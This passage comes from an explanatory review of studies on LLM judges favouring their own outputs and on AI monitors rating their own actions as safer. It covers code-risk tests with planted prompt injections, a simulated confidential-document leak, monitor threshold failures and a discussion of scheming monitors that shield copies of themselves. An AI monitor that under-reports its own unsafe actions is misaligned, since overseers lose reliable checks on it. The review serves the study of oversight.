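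The results stayed similar when the researchers controlled for length, changed the statistical model, or replaced the human scores with those of unrelated language models. Some quality differences may still have remained. All three human raters gave the same rating in 81% of cases, but their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, a measure that can be low when nearly all ratings are high. If the human scores miss some of what makes an answer good, the regression may count that quality as self-bias. The same could happen if the judge prefers a style that its own answers use and the human raters don't share that preference.

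### Another model's wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests whether harmful choices like those in Chen and colleagues' study have a cause beyond the difficulty of the questions. The researchers kept the question and the correct answer but replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. For tasks without a single correct answer, they used answers that other judges had ranked as worse.

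They applied this control to four earlier studies, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference when the judge's own answer was worse. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The remainder varied, as the following examples show.

| Judge | Task | Vote for its own worse answer | Difference from its vote for another model's worse answer |
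|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | General knowledge | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Gemma 2-9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

When Qwen2.5-72B judged wrong answers in mathematics, it voted for its own with an average probability of 54.1% and for other models' with about 34%, an excess of 20 points. This estimate rests on only 20 of its own wrong answers, but the model also had significant excesses of 19 points on general knowledge and 10 on programming. Larger models were again more likely to show self-preference.

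The average reduction of 89.6% can therefore mislead readers about a particular judge. On mathematics the average reduction was almost 99%, partly because several judges slightly favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, which offset the positive result for Qwen2.5-72B. A developer who plans to use one of the larger Qwen models would learn more from that model's figures than from the average.

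GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own inferior ones, which contradicts the simplest reading of Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-3.5 did the same. But GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and the same company made all three models. If GPT-5 favoured that company's models, it would have ranked their summaries as worse only when they were clearly bad, and the judges would have had good reason to reject them. The study checked GPT-5's instructions against a small set of human judgments, but this may not have removed such a bias.

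Two wrong answers can also be wrong in different ways, so one may be easier to reject. The researchers restricted the comparison first to other models' answers that made the same error, and then to models with similar overall accuracy. Both checks gave consistent results, though with more statistical uncertainty. They also found that judges were about as uncertain when comparing another model's wrong answer as when comparing their own, which fits the view that difficult questions cause much of the apparent bias.

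With this control in place, written reasoning helped less consistently, reducing self-preference for some judges and increasing it for others, including Qwen models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues. If reasoning helps a judge reject wrong answers from every model, it will favour its own wrong answers less often, but the gap between how it treats its own errors and other models' errors may not shrink.

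The part that the control removes still matters to an organisation that relies on a judge to catch errors. On general knowledge, Qwen2.5-3B gave more than half of its vote to its own wrong answers and almost as much to those of others. It has very little self-preference by this measure, but it is a poor monitor of anyone's answers.

### Results for more recent models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, several newer than those in the earlier studies. The models answered 100 open-ended requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

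Each judge compared its own answers with equally good ones, shown in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer both times when comparing answers from two other models. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no significant bias.

LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded its baseline by 23 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own answers, choosing them in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself, but the studies' methods differ too much to show that newer Claude models have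 reversed this preference.

Subtracting the baseline that Yang and colleagues define seems to remove only the effect of order, although they say it removes general preferences for style or length. Each pair of outside answers counts twice, once with each answer as the target, so a consistent judge will choose the target exactly half the time, whatever style it favors. If LongCat-Flash favors detailed answers and also writes them, this preference will still look like self-preference.

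The standard for equal quality is also rough. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by more than 0.25 on about half of the answers. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automated classification in 80% of deliberately difficult cases. Errors of this size could let some real quality differences affect the results, although the main findings held when the researchers made the standard stricter or looser.

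To reduce the bias, they asked strongly biased judges to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. The measured bias fell by 31.5% on average. Choosing separately may stop one attractive feature from influencing the whole judgment, but a judge that misunderstands the question could make the same mistake on several of the five points.

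### From preferring a text to flagging it

A judge can prefer its own text to another model's and still flag it, because a flag depends on whether the text is bad enough to report, not on which of the two is better. Suppose a judge scores texts out of 10 and flags everything below 6. If it gives its own bad answer a 4 and an equally bad one from another model a 3, it flags both. If the scores are 6 and 5, it flags only the other model's. A one-point advantage prevents a flag only when the answer would otherwise score just below the threshold.

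Comparisons can also make a small advantage look large. If two texts are equally good and a judge scores its own a tenth of a point higher, it could choose its own every time, although the difference would rarely change whether it flags a text. Llama 2 favoured its own summaries in Panickssery and colleagues' paired test but gave similar ratings to summaries from every source when it rated them one at a time.

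The single scores in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues are closer to what a monitor produces. A bonus of about 0.02 would matter little if a monitor flagged only scores below 0.5, but it could matter if the threshold were 0.95, where many of the scores lie. The study does not show how judges treat seriously bad work, because most of the answers were good and the regression assumes the same bonus at every level of quality.

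Chen and colleagues' harmful cases are more concerning because the judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one. A monitor usually has no correct version to compare with the work it checks, so it may find the error even harder to notice. But a judge that ranks its own wrong answer first might still report both answers as wrong if asked about each separately.

A direct test of under-reporting would show a judge its own bad texts and equally bad texts by others, one at a time, and compare how many of each it flags at the same threshold. It would also need good texts from both sources, to count false alarms. Most of the judges in these studies did not know who wrote each text. An AI agent that reviews its work in the same conversation can see that the work is its own, and that alone may change how it rates an identical action.

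## Monitors that rate their own actions as safer

A workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), tested this with phishing and other scams that try to get someone to click a harmful link. A model first rated the risk of clicking from 0 to 100. The experimenters then wrote the click into the conversation as something the model had just done, and asked for a new rating. Across 65 high-risk scenarios, the average rating fell from 82 to 61, although the model had the same information about the link both times. The abstract describes the action as rated 20% less risky, which roughly matches the 21-point drop on the 100-point scale, but the drop is about a quarter of the first rating.

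Between the ratings, however, the click both became the model's own and went from proposed to completed. A model might rate a completed click as safer no matter who made it, for example because nothing bad has happened yet. Khullar and colleagues published a much fuller version of the study in March 2026, and some of its tests can separate these explanations.

### Three ways to ask for a rating

Khullar and colleagues compare three ways of asking a model to rate a patch (a set of code changes) that it has written.

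| Format | Where the patch appears | Everyday equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's turn of a new conversation | Pasting code into a new chat for review |
| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant turn | Asking "is that right?" as a follow-up question |
| Same turn | In the response that also contains the rating | Asking for code and a confidence score together |

In the previous-turn and same-turn formats, only the structure of the conversation indicates who wrote the patch. Khullar and colleagues call this implicit attribution. In explicit attribution, the prompt identifies the author, for instance by asking the model to "rate your action".

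Implied authorship can be false. An experimenter can insert text the model never wrote into an assistant turn, a technique called prefilling, and the model has no memory outside the conversation to check it against. Researchers can therefore vary the real author separately from the implied one. A test is on-policy if the monitor generated the items it rates, and off-policy if another model or a person did. A model that rates its own patch in a fresh context is taking an on-policy test with no implied authorship. If someone else's patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, the test is off-policy, but the conversation implies that the model wrote the patch.

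### What the models had to rate

Khullar and colleagues used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from August 2025. They say they used ten models but list eleven. The four main tasks involved code and using a computer or email account.

For code correctness, the researchers took problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults that users reported in open-source software. The model received the relevant files, wrote a patch and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. Each problem comes with tests that show whether the patch works. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, had failed to solve, to get enough wrong patches to study.

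For code risk, the researchers added comments to the files that looked like notes from the project's maintainers. These comments were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. They told the model to do something unsafe, such as building a database query in a way that lets an attacker insert commands. The researchers kept only the patches that followed the instruction. Models then rated how dangerous each patch was, or decided whether to approve it for release.

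The computer-use task had 200 scenarios. Half were phishing or scam emails, and the rest included fake technical support, malware pop-ups and legitimate system notices. The researchers wrote the actions themselves, which made this task off-policy, and estimated the true risk of each one. The last task used simulated company emails from a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues. In these, an AI assistant that can forward confidential documents to outsiders learns that the company may replace it.

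Only the code correctness task has an independent test of whether each item is good or bad. Every patch in the code risk task was unsafe, so that task can measure how many unsafe patches a monitor lets through but not how many safe ones it would wrongly block.

### Worse at telling good code from bad

When a model rated its own patches, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given a failing patch and a working one, the model therefore rated the failing patch higher in about 1 in 100 pairs in a fresh context, 8 in 100 in the previous-turn format and 11 in 100 in the same-turn format.

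The models raised their ratings of failing patches more than their ratings of working ones. The scale may be part of the reason, since a patch rated 9 can gain only one point while a patch rated 3 can gain seven. Whatever the cause, the ratings of failing patches end up closer to those of working ones, which makes it harder for a developer who relies on the ratings to tell them apart.

The fresh-context figure of 0.99 is surprisingly high, given how poorly the code reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* did. The code and models were different, but a fresh context is unlikely to make a monitor almost perfect on ordinary software.

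Unsafe patches were also more likely to pass when the conversation implied that the model had written them. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. The practical effect depends on the original approval rate. A rise from 2% to 10% would let through 8 more unsafe patches in every 100, and a rise from 15% to 75% would let through 60 more.

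The planted comment might also explain the leniency towards unsafe code in the same-turn format. The comment is still in the conversation when the model rates the patch, so it might lead the model to accept the unsafe code as well as to write it. If the reviewer in a fresh context never sees the comment, the comparison would mix this effect with the effect of authorship.

### Complete reversals

Some individual ratings changed far more than the averages. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. A monitor with any sensible threshold would flag the leak in the first case and miss it in the second.

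Khullar and colleagues report that reversals towards leniency were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals towards strictness. We would expect some imbalance even without a bias, because most of the actions were risky and a rating that starts at 9 can only move far by going down. The workshop version had 65 high-risk and 35 low-risk scenarios, so random flips would produce about twice as many reversals towards leniency as towards strictness. The reported ratio is well above that, although the exact mix of risky and safe actions differs between the tasks.

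### When models judge one another

A model might give higher ratings in a follow-up question because the follow-up format raises ratings, regardless of who wrote the item. To test this, Khullar and colleagues had the models rate one another's work. They arranged the results in a matrix with a row for each rater and a column for each model that wrote the items. Each cell shows the average difference between an item's rating in a fresh context and its rating when it appeared in an assistant turn. On the diagonal, each model rates its own work.

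The invented ratings below illustrate part of one row. Model A rates the correctness of two patches, one it wrote and one model B wrote.

| Author of the patch | Fresh context | Previous turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Model B | 5.5 | 5.7 | +0.2 |

If the previous-turn format made model A rate patches higher in general, B's patch should also have gained about 1.5 points. If A only preferred its own style, it would have rated its own patch higher in both formats, and the subtraction in the last column would have removed that preference. The remaining difference is a bonus that A gives only when it wrote the patch and the patch appears in its own turn.

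In the real matrices for code correctness, code risk and short stories based on ethical dilemmas, the largest values are on the diagonal. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt cannot explain the effect, and that models must somehow recognise their own work.

The pattern has exceptions. Some models also became more lenient towards other models' work, and ratings in the computer-use task shifted considerably even though no tested model had produced the actions. This second exception is possibly because a click looks the same whoever makes it, whereas a patch contains many small choices that could reveal its author. A model that finds a click in its own turn would then have little reason to doubt that it clicked. But the computer-use task has no ratings of actions the models did produce to compare with, so the difference between a proposed and a completed action could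 still explain some of its results.

It is also somewhat unclear how the researchers produced the off-diagonal cells. The main text describes placing another model's patch in the rater's own turn, which keeps the format constant and makes the argument strong. An appendix describes telling the rater that a different model had generated the output. If they did that, both the real and the stated author changed, and the smaller off-diagonal values would be weaker evidence against a format effect.

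### When the prompt names the author

Telling a model that it wrote something had much less effect. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same unsafe patches in a fresh context and varied only the sentence about authorship. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. When the model had actually written the patch and the patch appeared in the model's own turn, the risk ratings fell well below that range.

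Chae and colleagues found a clearer effect of labels in August 2026, with ten models that included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove writing style from the comparison, they had each model choose 20 one-sentence story elements from the same list of 200. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Without labels, the judges showed no general preference for their own selections. This result accounts for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

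Judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was labeled "another language model". Who had actually made the selection had no significant effect on the rating. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "your own selection" label.

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. A difference of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Both are small compared with the phishing result, which is equivalent to an average drop of two points on a ten-point scale. Chae and colleagues also repeated their test with research proposals, where the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 and slightly lowered the score for feasibility. Models therefore do not always rate work more favourably when they think it is theirs.

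A gap between the two labels can also affect a monitor in different ways. Chae and colleagues compared each labelled score with the score the same judge had given without a label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own and left the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's and left the rest unchanged. Six of the judges raised scores for their own label and lowered them for the other. If the same habits carried over to safety ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 would report fewer of its own problems, while GPT-5.5 would be as strict with itself as with anonymous work and would raise more alarms about others. But none of these ratings concerned harmful actions or had a correct answer, so they are indirect evidence about monitoring.

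The place of the text matters more than a plain statement, possibly because a sentence in the user's turn is only a claim, which a model could give little weight. Models also learn during training from conversations in which the assistant's turns come from one continuous speaker, who usually stands by what came before. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it.

### A threshold that stops working

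Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions from other models, because they can reuse the set and compare monitors on the same items. Khullar and colleagues found that such tests can make a monitor look better than it is. On other models' code, the monitor's ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. On its own code, the AUROC was 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format.

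In the invented example below, a developer has 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless actions by other models. She wants the monitor to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The monitor then rates 200 equally harmful actions of its own, in the same conversation where it took them. For simplicity, harmless actions get the same scores whoever took them.

| Risk score | Harmful, by other models | Harmful, by the monitor | Harmless |
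|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 150 | 100 | 10 |
| 5–7 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| 3–4 | 6 | 30 | 300 |
| 0–2 | 4 | 20 | 1,600 |

On the other models' actions, a threshold of 5 catches 190 of the 200 harmful actions, exactly her target, and raises 100 false alarms. On the monitor's own actions, the same threshold catches 150, so 50 get through instead of 10. She could not have detected this increase from the original test.

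If she discovers the problem, she can lower the threshold to 3. The monitor then catches 180 of its own harmful actions, which is still below her 95% target, and false alarms rise from 100 to 400. To reach the target, she would have to flag some of the actions scored 0 to 2, where there are 80 harmless actions for each harmful one. The complete reversals in the email task would cause this kind of problem, because no useful threshold would catch a leak scored 0.

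If every score had dropped by two points, she could have lowered the threshold by two and flagged the same actions as before. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports something closer to this for essays about ethical dilemmas. Models rated the same essays as less harmful when they appeared in the model's own turn, but the ratings stayed highly correlated and the essays kept their relative ranking. The code results are closer to those in the table. She cannot know which kind of change she faces without testing the monitor on its own actions.

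Thresholds can also fail for monitors that never rate their own actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) studied monitors that read a language model's internal signals instead of asking it for a rating. A change in the set of tests or in the agent's behaviour could undermine a threshold even when the monitor stayed the same. Some of the loss in a real system may therefore come from new kinds of actions rather than from who took them.

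The same work gives a reason not to convert AUROC directly into missed flags. In one exploratory comparison, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of bad cases the monitor caught with a 10% limit on false alarms rose from 78% to 81%. A variant with a 5% limit caught fewer, so the improvement was not reliable. Still, the comparison shows that the drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 in Khullar and colleagues' study could mean many extra misses at one threshold and few at another.

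### Reasoning and possible causes

Many recent models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and developers can limit its length. More reasoning should reduce the bias if it comes from answering too quickly, but Khullar and colleagues found no consistent change when they varied this limit for Claude Sonnet 4 on the code risk task. The bias did weaken in some cases with longer reasoning. They suggest that this happened because the reasoning is missing from the conversation when the model gives its rating, so the patch looks less like something the model would have produced there.

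Neither familiar text nor a misunderstanding from training can explain the bias alone, because both would also affect the model's ratings in a fresh context, where it is stricter. The best candidate explanations depend on both the text and where it appears. For example, the model may recognise the patch as its own, or it may continue in a way that fits what the assistant has already done.

Habits from training may be enough to produce the second of these, without any self-protection. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models correct an error in their own turn as readily as the same error in outside material, and found that most, including Claude Sonnet 4, did so much less readily. Its proposed explanation is that training text contains few examples of speakers correcting themselves. A model trained on few examples of an assistant writing "that was wrong" may continue as if its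 earlier action were fine. The paper tested error correction rather than risk rating, so the explanation may not apply to monitors.

Khullar and colleagues also draw a conclusion about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Some researchers worry that a scheming monitor would recognise the actions of another copy of itself and deliberately not report them. The models in these experiments are very unlikely to be scheming, yet their monitoring fails in a similar way. A model's failure to flag the actions of another copy is therefore not decisive evidence of scheming, and showing that a model has no secret goals would not show that it monitors itself reliably.

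### Weak points in the evidence

The tasks were short and artificial. Khullar and colleagues did not study long sessions with many actions, or the effect of compressing the early part of a conversation to save space. The bias might grow as an agent builds on its own earlier choices, or it might shrink if the action is far back in the conversation when somebody asks for a rating.

The models chose few of the harmful actions freely. The experimenters wrote the clicks in the computer-use task, planted the instructions in the code task, and deliberately put the model under pressure in the email simulation. The researchers acknowledge that they could study extreme misbehaviour under natural conditions only to a limited extent. A model that has just done something harmful of its own accord may rate it differently from one that followed planted instructions.

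The researchers excluded cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one, because a model that denies having clicked a link cannot rate its own click. These refusals probably came more often from models that clearly recognized the danger. If so, the remaining cases make models look more lenient than they are when they find a harmful action in their own turn.

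The papers are also inconsistent about which format produces the strongest bias. Khullar and colleagues conclude that it is the same-turn format, which fits the AUROC of 0.89 against 0.92, but approvals of unsafe code increased most in the previous-turn format. The workshop version also describes the same-turn effect as the strongest in the computer-use task, but its table shows an average drop of 15.6 points for the same-turn format and 20.4 for the previous-turn format. The ranking may depend on the task, so neither format is a safe choice on this evidence.

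It is also unclear which model produced the AUROC figures. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but according to the chart's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code as the off-policy comparison. If the caption is right, the gap between 0.99 on other models' code and 0.89 on the monitor's own code is partly a comparison of two monitors, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been better at rating code. The paper also says that same-turn tests on prefilled items cannot be run with reasoning models and leaves those results out, yet it reports an AUROC for that combination.

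This uncertainty matters less for the comparison between formats, because the 0.99 for a model's own patches in a fresh context is a separate figure from the 0.99 for other models' patches. If the same model produced the fresh-context, same-turn and previous-turn ratings of its own code, then it became worse at separating good patches from bad when the patches appeared in its own turn. The claim that ordinary tests would miss the problem depends more on the doubtful comparison, though the matrices also support it independently.

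A different problem is that a table of results for individual models seems to mislabel the direction of bias. It ranks ten models by how far their ratings of essays shifted, from Claude 3.5 Haiku at +0.74 to Gemma 3 27B at −2.42, and labels the positive end as the more biased. That would mean seven of the ten were harsher on essays in their own turn, but the workshop version reports a shift towards leniency in 57% of previous-turn cases and towards strictness in only 15%. The numbers make more sense as changes in the harmfulness score, where a negative value means leniency. Gemma would then be the most biased of the ten, which also fits Khullar and colleagues' remark that smaller and openly available models tended to shift more.

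### Results from later models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of experiments independently, or on the strongest models of late 2026. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) is the closest test on a later model. It had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and planted five errors in each. The model then checked the work for errors, either in the session that had produced it or in a fresh session with only the finished piece.

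The fresh session had no clear advantage over a single review in the original session. It found 27% of the errors, compared with 28% for the single review, but raised fewer false alarms. On a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, the fresh session scored 28.6% and the single review 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The fresh session did better than a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%.

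The first version of Song's paper also reported a significant advantage over the single review. Song withdrew that claim after finding that one run's records might not be genuine model output, and excluded the run. Reviews were in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the original ones, which could have helped either side. The study is weak evidence in both directions because it has one author, one model and uncertain records.

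Even a more careful version of this experiment might have missed the bias that Khullar and colleagues describe, because the errors in Song's material were inserted deliberately, not made by the model while writing. That makes them closer to off-policy items, for which Khullar and colleagues often found little or no bias. A better test would keep the model's natural errors and use independent checks to find them.

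It would also need to include the reasoning that led to the work, since a real agent may have much of it in the conversation. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had models judge answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning behind them. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and only 23% were correct. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, it accepted about half of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 29% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it, because it could use the reasoning to find mistakes. But it also rejected more of the correct answers when it saw the reasoning, 44% instead of 9%.

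The prompts in that comparison did not have to imply that the judge was the author. A small model that reviews its work in the same conversation could therefore become more lenient simply because it can still read its own bad argument and be persuaded by it. A stronger model might notice the error when it reads the same argument, which would partly offset any leniency towards its own actions.

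## Models that return to their own answers and errors

A model that reviews its own patch too leniently may be sticking to its earlier implied judgment that the code was good, or it may favor the code because it wrote it. Multiple-choice questions come close to isolating the effect of the earlier judgment, because someone else writes the options and the model only picks one. If the model later overrates its pick, the reason cannot be that it wrote the text.

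### Rating, choosing and rating again

Khullar and colleagues ran a test of this kind alongside their code experiments. A model rated every option from 0 to 10, chose one, and then rated all the options again. The test used 1,200 mathematics and science questions from MMLU, 600 ethics questions on which the models rated harmfulness, and 1,000 invented questions with no right answer. The invented questions are useful because they rule out the possibility that a model raised its rating of an option after working out that it was correct.

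A rating might also rise just because an option appears in the conversation as the answer (anchoring). The control was to present other options as the answer too. Anchoring explains the rise if every option gains one point this way, but if the model's own choice gains two points and the others gain one, having chosen it seems to account for the extra point.

Even that extra point could be due to chance, because ratings vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model would rate option B at 7 on average but happens to give it a 6 the first time. If it then picks B, its second rating will probably be closer to 7. The experiment controls for this with a baseline in which the model also chooses an option, but the prompt doesn't present that option as the model's own. But any effect of choosing alone also occurs in the baseline, so the comparison doesn't measure it.

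The models favoured the option they had selected, on both correctness and harmfulness. But Khullar and colleagues describe the effect as weaker and less consistent across models than in their main tasks, which they expected because the models had not generated the material. This suggests that choosing an answer is enough to bias a model somewhat towards it, and that having written the material strengthens the bias. The comparison is loose, however, because picking a letter is a much smaller commitment than submitting a patch.

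### When the first answer stays in view

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how much an earlier answer influences a model's later one in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions.

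After the model answered, the researchers used a second prompt to give it another language model's opinion and stated accuracy, and to ask for a final answer. They invented this adviser, choosing whether it agreed, disagreed or offered no answer, and setting its stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The model could still see its first answer in half the conditions, and the researchers replaced that answer with "xx" in the other half. Hiding the answer removes the earlier commitment completely, which is impossible with people.

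| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | Almost 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.)

Without advice, the model had no new information when it answered again. It changed about one answer in eight when its first answer was hidden, and none when that answer was visible. Some of the changes it didn't make would probably have been improvements, because the model changed its answer more often when its initial confidence was low, and its confidence predicted correctness well (AUROC 0.88). Showing the model its first answer also left it about 21 percentage points overconfident in that answer.

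Because the first answer was a single letter, the model had no prose style to recognise and no reasoning to be persuaded by. This result is therefore better evidence than any of the code experiments that models stick to a verdict they have already given.

The researchers also tested whether the model was simply copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer. The model changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when shown its real, correct answer. It was therefore not simply copying, though it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. In another test, which used invented cities and gave all their latitudes in the prompt, the bias was about as large as before. A general preference for information in the conversation over knowledge from training therefore seems an unlikely cause.

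In the most informative variation, Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the model changed its answer 31.3% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown. If the model were treating a visible answer as evidence, another model's answer should have influenced it at least as much as its own, which it could work out again. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency.

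That result is hard to reconcile with Khullar and colleagues' finding that a plain statement of authorship barely affected ratings of code. The tasks differ, and a label may have more effect when the model has no other information to use. If the attributed answer was also moved out of the assistant's turn, its new position could explain part of the change.

### Overreacting to disagreement

The model that clung to its answer also gave way too easily when contradicted. How far it should have moved follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose the model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. Its confidence in B should fall to

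(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

This is a drop of 17 points, and B is still the better choice. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would be a drop of 43 points, leaving Gemma 37% confident in B, which is low enough for it to switch to A. When the adviser agreed, the change in confidence was only about 10% too large.

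The model even deferred to advisers with 50% accuracy on two-option questions, which is no better than chance. Their advice should not have affected its answers. But when such an adviser disagreed and the model's first answer was hidden, the model switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

When the model can see its first answer, its attachment to that answer partly offsets its overreaction to disagreement. The model still gave disagreement about twice its proper weight, which would lower its confidence in the example by 34 points, but seeing its answer would add back about 21. It would end at 67%, close to the correct 63%. A developer should not count on this balance, because it depends on somebody objecting. If a user only asks for a second look, nothing offsets the attachment to the first answer. If the user says the answer is wrong, the model may retract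 a correct one, so a flag obtained by arguing with a monitor is poor evidence of a problem.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. But simple deference should also have made the models give too much weight to an adviser who agreed with them, and they hardly did.

GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same attachment to visible answers. The researchers could not measure o1-preview's overreaction because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities they needed. All these models are now old, but the findings remained in the version that Kumaran and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) also found that models rate options more favourably after choosing them. The effect varied greatly with the prompt's wording and how much of the earlier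 conversation remained. It was larger when the models were led to believe they were in control, and it may be smaller in larger models.

### The same error in two places

Kumaran and colleagues asked explicitly for a second decision, whereas *Self-Correction Bench*, by the independent researcher Ken Tsui, tests whether models correct errors without being asked. It places the same error either in the user's message or at the end of the model's own unfinished response, and records whether the model then reaches the right answer. The errors range from the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

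Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn / accuracy after the same error in the user's turn).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that do not reason at length before answering. This figure is the relative drop in recovery when an error is in the model's own response instead of the user's message, not the share of errors missed. With a blind spot of 64.5%, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's messages recovers from about 28 of the same errors in its own response. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

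Because the model can correct the error in a user's message, its failure to correct the same error in its own response cannot be due to ignorance. But a false statement from a user calls for a reply, whereas a response that ends with "The answer is 3" looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the error's apparent author from its position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship. A monitor's situation is also different because it has been asked to look for problems.

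The gap was much smaller for errors the models had really made. When Tsui moved such errors into the user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Even this may overstate the benefit, since the sample contained only errors that a model had already failed to correct, and a second attempt in the same place might also have caught a few. Most of the errors they missed probably reflect things the models did not know, although a model can also overlook a mistake in a user's message that it is able to correct.

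### Training data and the word "Wait"

Tsui blames the shortage of self-correction in training text, since people who write example answers tend to supply polished ones. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". The typical example contained none in five ordinary training collections, but in two collections generated by reasoning models it contained 30 and 170.

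Tsui tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, which suggests it had learned a habit rather than new facts. Reasoning models, which see many such examples in training, had little or no blind spot.

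Adding the word "Wait" after the error and letting the model continue reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. For Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with reasoning on.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models by recording their internal activity at the end of the error, once with the error in the user's turn and once with it in the model's, and averaging the difference. Subtracting this average difference while the model processed an error in its own turn made it correct more errors, including on problem sets not used to calculate the difference. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the internal activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. The model may have learned that a correction tends to follow the word.

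Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Kumaran and colleagues' results make this a serious concern, because a word that implies a mistake could have the same effect as disagreement from an adviser. Anyone who wants to use "Wait" in a monitor should first test it on sound work and count the false alarms.

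*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of self-correction methods, reports more favourable results. These methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but they add little for models that already reason well, and simply asking a model to work step by step was competitive. The benchmark measures final accuracy after revision, not whether a model would report its own error, so its results are compatible with a blind spot.

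### Escalation of commitment in language models

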